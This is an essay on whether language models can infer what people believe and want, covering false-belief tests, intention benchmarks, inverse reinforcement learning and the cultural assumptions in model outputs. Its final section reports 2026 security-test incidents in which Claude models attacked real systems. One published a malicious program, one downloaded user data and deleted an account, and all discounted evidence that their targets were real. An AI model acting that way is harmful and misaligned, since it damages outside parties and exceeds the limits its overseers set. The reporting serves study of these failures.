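In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski tested language models on specially written versions of the false-belief tasks used with children. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) summarises the version of his study published in 2024, in which he tested 11 models and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5, which had learned only from text, put the probability that Sam believed the bag held chocolate at 99 per cent.

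In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed two of these stories so that the character would no longer be mistaken. In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box.

| Change to the story | Belief GPT-3.5 attributed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam: chocolate | 95% |
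| Sam can't read | Sam: chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her it is popcorn | Sam: chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam: chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John: the old place | 94% |
| Mark tells John by telephone that he will move the cat | John: the old place | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark: the old place | 99% |

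Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine answers 100 small multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. GPT-3.5 was also inconsistent. When told that Sam was delighted to find the transparent bag and asked what she loves eating, it favoured popcorn, but an accidental extra space in the prompt reversed this.

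The test also had weaknesses. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a reply, evidently Kosinski's, pointing out that Ullman had altered only two of 40 tasks. The altered cat stories also kept the sentence saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which could mislead a hurried reader. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave 757 people stories with this kind of alteration, and the people also failed on half of them.

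Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, later looked for the step at which the models went wrong by adding one missing inference at a time to stories about transparent containers. Each question offered two answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
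| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

GPT-4 mostly failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise its contents. The word "transparent" doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since explaining it made no difference. The result for the last version wasn't just due to its length or its mention of a mental state, since GPT-4 scored only 27 per cent when the story said that the character recognised what the label said.

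The missing inference is about what Sam can see, so models could learn it poorly from text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models taught only through language have never seen a transparent bag. But a blind reader could work out what Sam sees from knowing what "transparent" means. GPT-4, which some studies class as trained on images, did no better on the basic story than the text-only GPT-3.5. It seems at least as likely that the models fail because they tend to follow the familiar plot, in which the label misleads.

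### Models and people on the same tests

Strachan and colleagues gave people and models the same written questions from five kinds of test. To guard against memorised answers, they wrote new items for every test that had already been published. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B were trained only on text, but it is uncertain whether GPT-4 was. The table compares each model's score with people's.

| Test | What the reader has to work out | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
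|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Where someone will look for a moved object | Same | Same | Same |
| Irony | Whether a remark is meant literally | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting | What an indirect remark is asking for | Better | Same | Worse |
| Strange stories | Why a character bluffed or was sarcastic, for example | Better | Same | Worse |
| Social blunders | Whether the speaker knew the remark was hurtful | Worse | Worse | Better |

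The hinting test is the closest to judging what somebody wants, and a text-only model matched people on it.

The odd results on social blunders were misleading. In one story, Lisa calls her friend's new curtains horrible, and the reader has to say whether Lisa knew they were new. GPT-4 usually recognised that the friend would be hurt, but answered that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew, which is strictly true. When the researchers asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time.

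LLaMA2-70B's success was also less impressive than it looked, because the right answer in this test was always that the speaker didn't know. The researchers wrote new stories in which the speaker's remark implied ignorance, implied knowledge or implied neither. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 changed their answers accordingly. LLaMA2-70B didn't distinguish between stories that implied knowledge and stories that implied neither.

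Strachan and colleagues suggest that the false-belief task may be easier for a model because it has no viewpoint of its own. A child has to set aside what she knows, but a model may have no competing view to suppress. If so, matching scores on the task don't show that people and models find the answer in the same way. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (2025), a letter about Kosinski's results, Pang and colleagues make a related point and ask researchers to test whether learned associations could explain those results.

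More recent models do better on the standard tests. The leading ones match people on many of them, according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Their answers are less dependable when the stories are slightly altered. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites studies as recent as 2026 that still found inconsistency.

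### Whether models keep track of who believes what

Researchers can look for beliefs in a model's internal states as well as in its answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study of two small text-trained models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The researchers gave the models false-belief stories and fitted simple formulas, called linear probes, to try to predict from the models' internal activity both what the main character believed and what was true. In a story where someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one without Maxi knowing, the prediction for Maxi's belief should be the blue cupboard and the prediction for the truth should be the green one.

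The probes could detect the character's belief and the facts separately, so the models had distinct representations of the two. A probe can detect information that a model never uses, but the study also had results on tasks other than the one used to fit the probes. The overview takes these results as a sign that the representations affect behaviour. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions represented beliefs more reliably.

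This makes it harder to claim that text-trained models have no representation of belief at all. But the edited beaker in Andreas's survey involves only the state of the world, so it is a simpler case than Maxi's chocolate, and both are simpler than a person with several conflicting desires.

### From knowing to acting

A model can describe a concept correctly and still fail to notice when it applies. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot about human dignity. All three answered three direct questions well, such as whether a policeman violated an Indian man's dignity by ordering him off the pavement in nineteenth-century South Africa. They then posed four practical problems in which dignity or well-being was at stake but not mentioned. Of the chatbots' 12 responses, one clearly succeeded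 and two partly succeeded. The test used only seven prompts, and the chatbots date from 2023 and early 2024.

Moore and colleagues tested whether a model could find out what someone wants and use that to persuade them. A persuader must get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals, each of which affects three things the target may like or dislike. The target doesn't know all the effects at first. It will choose the persuader's proposal if told two particular facts, but a different one if told everything.

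In one game about AI policy, the persuader wants proposal A and the target initially prefers C. The target likes fast development, safety and public trust. If it learns that A speeds up development and C reduces safety, it switches to A. But if it also learns that B speeds up development and increases public trust, it chooses B.

In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information. Sometimes the persuader could see the target's knowledge and preferences, and sometimes it had to ask about them. The model was o3, a multimodal model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

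| Persuader | Success when wants were shown | Success when wants were hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | 29% |
| o3 | 65% | 6% |

When o3 knew what the target wanted, it was far better than people at choosing what to say, but when it had to find out, it did no better than someone revealing facts at random. It asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and disclosed more than twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5), although disclosing too much loses the game.

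Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 relies on associations between mental states and behaviour, whereas people use a causal understanding of the two. They accept that poor planning over several steps could produce the same scores. The finding that o3 acted before it knew enough is more useful to someone who has to rely on such an assistant. Acting too early is a failure to apply the concept of wanting, and better knowledge of people in general wouldn't necessarily correct it.

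Success in persuasion can also hide this failure. When human volunteers took the target's place and played assigned preferences, o3 succeeded in 51 per cent of the games in which those preferences were hidden, and human persuaders in 34 per cent. The difference was not reliable, but o3 clearly no longer did worse than people. Human targets may reveal what they want without being asked, or give in to a well-phrased argument that has little to do with their preferences.

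Results differ in games against an opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk. A program playing the employer decided whether to inspect and adapted to the player's choices and expectations. People earned about 27 points a round. GPT-5, a multimodal model, earned 26.6, which was not reliably different from people's score. GPT-4.1, also multimodal, earned 18.5, and DeepSeek, which had learned only from text, earned 18.0.

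The weaker models improved greatly when the prompt told them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. GPT-4.1 rose to 27.8 and DeepSeek to 25.1. The multimodal Gemini 2.0 Flash also rose, from 14.2 to 22.4. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, and Gemini did worse than chance, so the higher scores do not show that the models already understood the employer and only needed a reminder to use that understanding. Without the extra instruction, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek had shirked in at least 95 per cent of rounds, which made them easy to catch. Much of the benefit probably came from breaking that habit.

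In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 scored higher than people did against every opponent. The opponents were programs that reasoned to different depths, from one that ignored what the player was thinking to one that accounted for the player anticipating its moves. As the opponents got more sophisticated, people's scores fell slightly and GPT-5's rose. DeepSeek did worse than people overall.

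By August 2025, at least one model could use its estimate of another player's reasoning at least as well as people do. But both players knew the rules and what the other was trying to win. An assistant often has to work out the goal, and even if it judges the goal correctly, it may not choose the right action. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini, a small multimodal model, often chose the wrong action for a speaker's meaning and situation. Its performance did not clearly differ between questions about beliefs and questions about beliefs about other beliefs.

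### Recognising what people intend

*IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, May 2026) is a benchmark that tests how well models recognise intentions. It combines 49 existing collections of questions, conversations and other texts from 12 areas, including banking enquiries, scientific writing, online abuse and customer support. A model reads a text and chooses, from up to ten options, what the writer or speaker intends. For instance, a scientist might cite a paper to use its data or methods.

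Some questions have more than one right answer, so the score, called F1, gives partial credit. If P is the share of the model's choices that are right and R is the share of the right answers it chose,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A model that picks one of two right answers and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so it scores 67 per cent. A model that guessed one option at random would score about 15 per cent over the whole test.

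None of the 20 models reached 60 per cent on the 12,909 questions in the main test. Yin and colleagues estimated human performance at about 81 per cent without having anyone take the test. They based the estimate largely on how well the people who labelled the original collections had agreed with one another, but more than half of the collections supplied no agreement figure. Some of the agreement measures subtract the agreement expected by chance, so they aren't percentages of correct answers. The models may well do worse than people, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

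On a harder set of 470 questions, GPT-5.4 scored 11.7 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 16.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.5. All three are multimodal. Seventeen of the 20 models did worse than random guessing, partly because the researchers kept only questions that every open-source model had already got wrong, which guaranteed low scores for those models.

Further training helped a great deal. Yin and colleagues trained two text-only models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on up to 262,759 labelled examples from the same collections.

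| Model | Main test, before | Main test, after | Hard set, before | Hard set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.1 | 70.5 | 3.6 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 69.7 | 5.3 | 30.0 |

Two small models that had never processed an image outperformed the leading multimodal models. Text was evidently enough for many of these judgments once the models had examples of what the labels meant.

It is less clear what the models learned from this training. The researchers tested whether it carried over to new areas by leaving one area out of the training and then testing the model on it. Qwen3-4B gained 24 points on general questions and 15 on questions about the coronavirus pandemic, but less than two and a half points on the main test in seven of the 12 areas, including smart assistants, online abuse, e-commerce and news. Yin and colleagues describe these results as strong generalisation, but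 most of the 32-point improvement seems to have come from learning how people had labelled each kind of text. That is useful for an assistant with a fixed job, but it doesn't amount to a better general understanding of what people intend.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of training on pictures on how well models judge goals. GPT-5 did better than DeepSeek, and the trained Qwen3 models did better than GPT-5.4, but the models also differed in size, maker and training. A fair comparison would ask a text-trained model the same questions about people's goals before and after further training on pictures, as researchers have done for knowledge of the senses.

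### What "It's cold in here" asks for

Strachan and colleagues open with an example in which someone tells a friend standing near a closed window that it's a bit hot, as a polite way of asking them to open it. To see which part of such a request a model can learn from text, suppose a woman says "It's cold in here" to an assistant that controls the heating in her flat.

Her words describe the temperature without mentioning the heating or asking for anything, so an assistant that took them literally could agree with her and do nothing. She probably wants to be warmer. She also assumes the assistant won't heat the flat to 35 degrees or wake the baby by slamming a window. A model can learn all of this from what people write about cold rooms, stuffy rooms and sleeping babies, and the hinting test suggests that text-trained models can usually infer the request from such a remark.

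Which action would help depends on facts outside the text. If the window is open, shutting it may be better than turning up the heating. If the boiler has broken down, she may want the assistant to call an engineer. A cheesemaker inspecting a cellar could say the same words with satisfaction, and would be annoyed if someone warmed it up. Even a model that can list all these possibilities can't determine from four words which one applies. Written readings from a thermometer and a window sensor might supply the missing information, but the transparent bag example shows that a model may have the relevant fact and still not use it.

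A speaker's earlier actions can also be evidence of what they mean. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman tidying a room who asks a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" If she has just put several books in a box, she probably wants the book on the sofa.

Wan and colleagues trained small models to work out the task the person had in mind before planning what the robot should do. These models succeeded 64.5 per cent of the time on average, better than similar models that went straight from the request to the action, and better than GPT-4 prompted to follow the same steps. They had been trained from scratch on household tasks of this kind, which partly explains their advantage over GPT-4. They were also given a text description of the whole household, including what was on the sofa and what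 the woman had already put in the box. A robot in a real room would first have to establish those facts itself.

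## Inferring what someone wants when concepts differ

When someone asks a robot to pass a book from the sofa, the robot can usually assume that the person knows what is on the sofa. Other actions make sense only to an observer who realises what the person doesn't know. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane while waiting to cross a busy road. An observer who assumes she knows about the bike lane may conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

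Concept alignment means that an AI system and a person understand a situation through the same concepts. Rane and colleagues argue that it has to come before any attempt to give the system the person's values, because what people want depends on the concepts they use. People plan with a construal, a simplified picture of the situation that may leave out real options and dangers. For example, a pedestrian's construal may leave out a bike lane because she lacks the concept or because she has it but isn't applying it just then. She ends up standing in the same place either way.

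### From actions to wants

In reinforcement learning, a program receives numerical rewards and learns which actions earn the most. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches what someone does and infers the rewards that would explain it. These rewards represent what the person wants, and they are more useful to know than the actions alone because they also apply in new situations. For example, someone who sees a friend avoid spinach at home can infer that she dislikes it and predict that she will avoid it in a restaurant.

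The standard method asks how probable each possible set of rewards, R, is after the observer has seen the person's path. By Bayes' rule,

P(R | path) = P(path | R) × P(R) / P(path).

Here P(R) is how probable the observer thought those rewards were beforehand, and P(path | R) is how likely a person with those rewards would be to take that path. To calculate the second figure, the observer usually assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture of her surroundings. Rane and colleagues drop this assumption and infer her picture as well:

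P(R, construal | path) = P(path | R, construal) × P(R, construal) / P(path).

The observer now looks for the combination of wants and understanding that best explains the path. To find the probability of a particular want, the observer adds up the probabilities of every combination that includes it.

### Alice's coffee

Rane and colleagues imagine Alice, who is looking for coffee. She would much rather go to a family bakery than a fast-food shop, but she can reach the bakery's courtyard only by walking through a building. The building is unlocked, but if she doesn't know that, she will go to the fast-food shop.

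Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an observer watches Alice for three days. On two of them, the only way to the bakery is through the building, and she goes to the fast-food shop. On the third, both shops are open to the street, and she goes to the bakery. Before watching, the observer thinks Alice is equally likely to prefer either shop, and equally likely to know or not know about the passage. Each day, with probability .95, she goes to the shop she prefers among those she believes she can reach.

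| Alice prefers | Knows of the passage | Two fast-food days | Bakery day | Probability of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | .05 × .05 | .95 | .0024 |
| Bakery | No | .95 × .95 | .95 | .8574 |
| Fast food | Yes | .95 × .95 | .05 | .0451 |
| Fast food | No | .95 × .95 | .05 | .0451 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the passage uses only the two "yes" rows. The probability that she prefers the bakery is then .0024/(.0024 + .0451), or 5 per cent. An observer who allows that she may or may not know about it uses all four rows and gets (.0024 + .8574)/.95, or about 90 per cent. Both observers saw the same three trips and made the same assumptions about how reliably she chooses.

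Even if the second observer had started out thinking there was only a 5 per cent chance that Alice didn't know about the passage, the three trips would have raised the probability that she prefers the bakery to 50 per cent. The third day is essential because it is the only one on which her choice depends on her taste whether or not she knows about the passage. After the first two days alone, an observer who began with even odds on her knowledge would put the probability that she prefers the bakery at only about a third.

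### How large the error can be

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much worse an assistant could do in the real world if it ignored a person's construal:

loss ≤ D × γ × Rmax / (1 − γ)².

D is the largest difference between what an action does and what the person thinks it does, on a scale from 0 to 2. Rmax is the largest reward or penalty at stake. γ (gamma) is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay, so the distant future matters a great deal when γ is close to 1. The possible loss grows with the size of the misunderstanding, the size of the stakes and how far ahead the consequences reach.

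The limit is informative only for small misunderstandings. If γ is .9 and Rmax is 1, nobody can lose more than 20 in total. A slight misunderstanding (D = .1) gives a limit of 9. But someone who mistakes an open door for a wall is as wrong as possible about what happens when she walks into it (D = 2), and the limit is then 180, well above the maximum possible loss. For cases like Alice's, the formula therefore can't show whether the loss would be large in practice.

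The test used simulated walkers in three simple mazes. Each maze had a pink goal, a yellow goal, and square blocks in the way. Some blocks had a light-coloured notch that a walker could pass through, but some walkers treated the whole block as solid. In the hardest case, the walker preferred the pink goal but ignored the notches, and could reach the pink goal in only one of the three mazes. The standard method inferred with high confidence that this walker preferred yellow. The method that also inferred the walker's construal correctly inferred a preference for pink, and did as well as the standard method in the other cases.

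One hundred people then watched replays of the same paths and judged whether each walker knew about the notches and which goal the walker preferred. In the hardest case, 70 per cent got the preference right, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three. Across the four cases, people's judgments of preference correlated at .97 with the method that inferred construals and at .76 with the standard method, though four cases are very few for a correlation.

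The instructions also helped these people by telling them that the notches were hard to see, that some walkers might not be paying attention to them, and that a goal might therefore seem out of reach. The experiment shows that most people can allow for a gap in someone's knowledge once they know what to look for, but not that they would think of it themselves, as an observer of the pedestrian would have to. Rane and colleagues gave their program the same advantage by telling it in advance that notches were the feature a walker might overlook. They acknowledge that real situations have countless features that someone might miss.

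### Why behaviour is not enough

Even the more careful observer of Alice assumed that she usually goes to the shop she likes better, an assumption her trips couldn't support. Suppose instead that she knows about the passage but goes to the shop she likes *less* 95 per cent of the time. The same three trips would then make it 95 per cent likely that she prefers the bakery, compared with the first observer's 5 per cent. No number of further trips could rule out this possibility, absurd as it sounds.

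Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They divide a person into a reward function R, which says what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all her mistakes and biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π, where

p(R) = π.

For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner connects the two. Three extreme explanations therefore fit everything Alice will ever do:

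- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants nothing at all, and her actions have no purpose.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and always gets it wrong.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that this preference favours the wrong explanations. Each of the three extreme explanations needs little more than a description of Alice's behaviour, while a sensible one also has to specify her tastes, what she overlooks and how strongly each bias affects her. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of one's social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need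 to include such details.

Any sensible explanation of Alice's behavior has a counterpart in which she wants the opposite of everything and her planner reverses those wants, so she acts the same way. The counterpart takes hardly any more code, so an observer can't even tell whether Alice likes coffee or hates it by choosing the simpler explanation.

Some parts of this argument are more secure than others. The proof that any wants can fit any behaviour takes two lines. The results about simplicity depend on using a reasonable programming language, which nobody has defined precisely. Armstrong and Mindermann call the claim that sensible explanations are complicated a conjecture, and support it with examples. But the proof alone shows that better data can't replace assumptions, because it holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

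People still manage to judge one another's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they call *normative assumptions*.

### Whether text can supply the assumptions

Stuart Armstrong later proposed that language models could supply the normative assumptions that behaviour lacks, because human writing is full of them. A novelist who writes that a man missed his train might add that he overslept, or that he had been hoping for an excuse to stay. A model trained on many such passages could learn which wants people usually infer from which actions, and which actions they regard as mistakes.

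Armstrong tried this on GPT-3, which was trained on text. In one question, the chess champion Garry Kasparov makes a weak move against a computer with $700,000 at stake. GPT-3 answered that he definitely wanted to win. In another, he makes the same move against his young daughter, whom he is trying to encourage. GPT-3 answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. Both answers are sensible, although his motive was almost explicit in the second question. Models' mixed scores on recognising intentions suggest that they have learned many such assumptions but don't always apply them.

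This proposal gets round the impossibility result only by assuming that writers mostly mean what they say and are mostly right about one another. Writing is also behaviour, so someone who writes "I wanted the bakery" could in principle mean the reverse. An engineer who relies on a model's reading of people is making this assumption, which is reasonable, but no amount of text could justify it without circularity. Armstrong adds that a model might use a phrase such as "human flourishing" correctly in writing and still not mean what people mean by it.

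#### Whose assumptions

Models have learned to assume that people are more rational than they really are. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, had models predict which of two gambles people would choose in nearly 10,000 problems. A perfectly rational gambler would always choose the gamble with the higher expected value, the average payout over many plays. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated with that rule at .94, but people's actual choices correlated with it at only .48. GPT-4o's answers were closer to what people had done when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose.

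The researchers then reversed the task, asking models to infer what someone liked from what she chose. GPT-4o's answers correlated at .97 with people's, because people also expect others to choose rationally. This supports Armstrong's proposal, since the model's inferences rest on much the same assumptions as human observers'. But if Alice goes to the fast-food shop out of habit, a model and a human observer may well make the same mistake of inferring that she likes it there.

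Human observers don't all agree about what someone wants, either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Suppose an eldest son turns down a job abroad to stay near his parents. One observer may think he wants the job and is giving in to pressure, while another may think he wants to look after his parents and the job was only a temptation.

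Models seem to lean towards the first reading. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three leading models ten personal dilemmas, on subjects such as arranged marriage and duty to parents, as if from users in ten countries. Two other models rated the advice from 1 to 5 for how individualist it was. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries, and the gap was largest for Nigeria (1.85). For Japan, whose survey answers were the most individualist of the ten, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers.

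Jeripity Venkata attributes the result for Japan to outdated stereotypes in the training data. But advice that was the same everywhere would also tend to be too individualist for the least individualist countries and not individualist enough for the most individualist one. A 3 for a piece of advice also probably doesn't mean the same as a 3 calculated from a survey question about divorce, so the differences between countries are more informative than the size of any one gap.

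A second study supports the general direction but not exact measurements. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten survey questions to 12 models, including Chinese ones and one built for Arabic speakers. All ten models that answered enough questions fell on the self-expression side of the cultural map, where Western countries tend to be. But in 42 per cent of cases, rewording the prompt or repeating the question changed a model's answer by more than models typically differed from one another. Changing the prompt's tone could move a model as far on the map as the distance between two countries.

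The same question arises about disability, because people without a disability write much of the text about disabled people. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), GPT-4, Claude and Llama rated comments as more ableist than disabled people did, especially when the comments weren't ableist. A later experiment in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) had better results. Disabled participants agreed with GPT-4o's notes on ableist language as much as with notes by trained members of the disabled community, although they valued the emotional depth of the human notes. So a model can come close to a group's judgments, but researchers have to ask the group to know whether it has.

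#### What people seldom write down

People seldom write about obvious wants, just as they seldom mention the typical colours of animals. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives the example that "people murder" occurs more often in text than "people breathe". A model that treated frequency as importance would badly misjudge human priorities. But a model can learn an unstated want from what people write when that want goes unmet. For example, many people describe the panic of being unable to breathe, though few write that they want to.

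Other wants are hard to put into words even for the person who has them. Someone may prefer one of two letters without being able to say why. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) examines cases where people's preferences among texts differed from what a list of stated criteria predicted. Two language models described what the list had missed, and the researchers turned 89 of these descriptions into measurements that could be checked on other texts. This approach can recover unstated reasons that are visible in the text. It would be much harder to use to learn how firmly someone likes a carer to hold her arm, because the evidence is in the grip itself, which neither person may ever describe.

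### When the observer lacks a bodily concept

In the bike-lane and coffee examples, the observer knows something that the person doesn't. A machine with sensory gaps may instead lack concepts that the person has. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, give the example of a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian. They say the car had no concept of someone crossing the road away from a crossing. Considering several construals doesn't help, because an observer can consider only those it has the concepts to represent.

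An observer that lacks a concept of the body could misjudge what someone wants. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes a user who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee by steering it with a joystick. She wants to keep the cup upright, but she can't control the arm well enough, and even her best attempt spills most of the coffee. A robot that assumes anyone can make any movement will conclude that she wanted to spill it, since other movements would have spilled less.

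Methods of this kind usually assume that people are more likely to choose a path the more it rewards them:

P(path | R, options) = e^(β × R(path)) / Σ e^(β × R(option)).

The sum covers all the paths the person could have taken, and β (beta) measures how reliably she chooses the better ones. Suppose she spills three-quarters of the coffee, β is 5, and the robot initially thinks she is equally likely to want to spill as much or as little as possible. Her reward is the fraction spilled if she wants to spill, and minus that fraction if she doesn't. If the robot believes she could have spilled none, a quarter, a half, three-quarters or all of it, it calculates a 92 per cent chance that she wants to spill. If it realises she could only have spilled three-quarters or all of it, it calculates a 78 per cent chance that she wants to keep the coffee in the cup.

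This user's choice depends on the options her body and the controls allow, just as Alice's depended on the options she knew about. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore compare what a person did only with similar or simpler movements, such as a shakier version of the same path. They prove that a robot that overestimates people's abilities can become certain but wrong about what they want, while one that underestimates them will at worst learn nothing. Ten students then taught a real robot three tasks, including the coffee task. The robot inferred what they wanted more accurately with the new method than when it assumed they could make any movement. The students struggled because the researchers had made the controls awkward, so the study didn't test how well the method works for people with a physical disability.

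To avoid this mistake, the robot needs to know that some people can't hold a cup level however much they want to. People can put that into words, so the robot can learn it without knowing what a trembling hand feels like. Estimating more exactly what someone can do would be harder from text, because text-trained models matched people's concepts of movement poorly.

### What a sentence can repair

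*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) used language to correct a similar misunderstanding. A person guides a robot arm carrying a mug along a curved path past a laptop. She may want the robot to avoid the laptop, stay close to her, or just move in curves, and the path fits all three goals. If she adds "Stay away from the laptop", only the first goal fits both the path and her words.

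The researchers described the scene to the robot's learning program in 19 numbers, such as the positions of the arm, the laptop and the person. A language model read each instruction and marked which numbers mattered. Training penalized the program if its estimate of the reward changed when one of the other numbers did. An earlier method that also used instructions, but without this step, needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

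Even a vague sentence can help. If the person says only "Stay away", the robot can't tell from the words what to avoid, but her path bends away from something. A language model compared each path with the shortest possible one and inferred the full instruction correctly 76 per cent of the time. It had few options to choose from, since the instruction could only be to approach or avoid the table, the laptop or the person. The model also received all the positions as numbers, so it didn't have to detect the laptop.

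A sentence could fix the coffee example in the same way, without giving the robot a trembling hand. If the user says "I can't hold it level with this joystick", a robot that understands her can leave the level paths out of its calculation. That is the change that moved its estimate from a 92 per cent probability that she wanted to spill the coffee to a 78 per cent probability that she didn't. If she says "Keep it upright", the robot hardly needs the calculation.

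But people explain themselves only when they realise they need to. *Alignment Games* (2026) points out that two people working together can use the same words but understand the task differently without noticing. It proposes ways for a person and an AI system to uncover such differences while they work. The user may not think to mention the joystick, because she can see it is awkward and assumes the robot can too.

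Asking people what they want can also change their answers. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes a study in which 20 people compared their own account of their values with one inferred by a language model. One participant found she had misread survey questions that the model had interpreted correctly. By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. But the model's account also changed how participants saw themselves, so their agreement with it is weak evidence that it was right before they saw it.

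Alice has a different difficulty, because she can't tell anyone that she doesn't know about the passage. If someone asked, she could say that she would rather have gone to the bakery. An assistant could also tell her that the building is unlocked and see where she goes the next day. If she goes through it to the bakery, the probability that she prefers the bakery rises from 90 to over 99 per cent. If she goes back to the fast-food shop, that probability falls to about a third.

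## Models that misjudged their situation in the security tests of 2026

In 2026, several AI models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Investigators had to work out whether the models had misunderstood their situation or would have done the same thing anyway. Someone watching Alice, who went to the wrong shop because she didn't know about a passage, faces much the same problem. The AI models are recent and multimodal, so the incidents don't test what text alone can teach. But the incidents help to separate having a concept from applying it and acting on it, because the models could answer questions about real people, simulations and harm, and still attacked real targets.

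### Four break-ins during exercises

Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In each, a Claude model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information as an exercise. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The instructions did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. As is usual in these tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

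| Model | What it entered or attacked | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | A public software library and a security firm's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | An unrelated organisation's system | A copy set up for other competitors |
| Opus 4.7 | A company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | An unrelated organisation's computer | Part of the exercise |

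Mythos 5 published a malicious program that 15 outside machines installed, all of them probably run by security firms that check new software. Opus 4.7 downloaded users' data and deleted an account. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to end the exercise, but another configuration error stopped the command from working.

In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In its September assessment, it withdrew that explanation, which had relied too heavily on the reasoning the models wrote out between actions. It concluded instead that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

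Mythos 5 failed to connect a description correctly with the world. The instructions described a closed exercise, and it kept using that description after its commands had begun to reach real machines. Its words still had a causal link to things in Pavlick's sense, since what it uploaded to a supposedly simulated library arrived in the real one, but it was wrong about what they were linked to.

### Discounted evidence

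To find out whether Mythos 5 could have recognised its surroundings, Anthropic showed each result the model had received from its software tools, without the rest of the run, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly described the evidence as real after only 1 per cent of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation after 72 per cent and didn't address the question after the rest. Being asked the question helped the copies, but that can't explain the whole gap, because even when Mythos 5 did take a position, it called the evidence real less than 2 per cent of the time.

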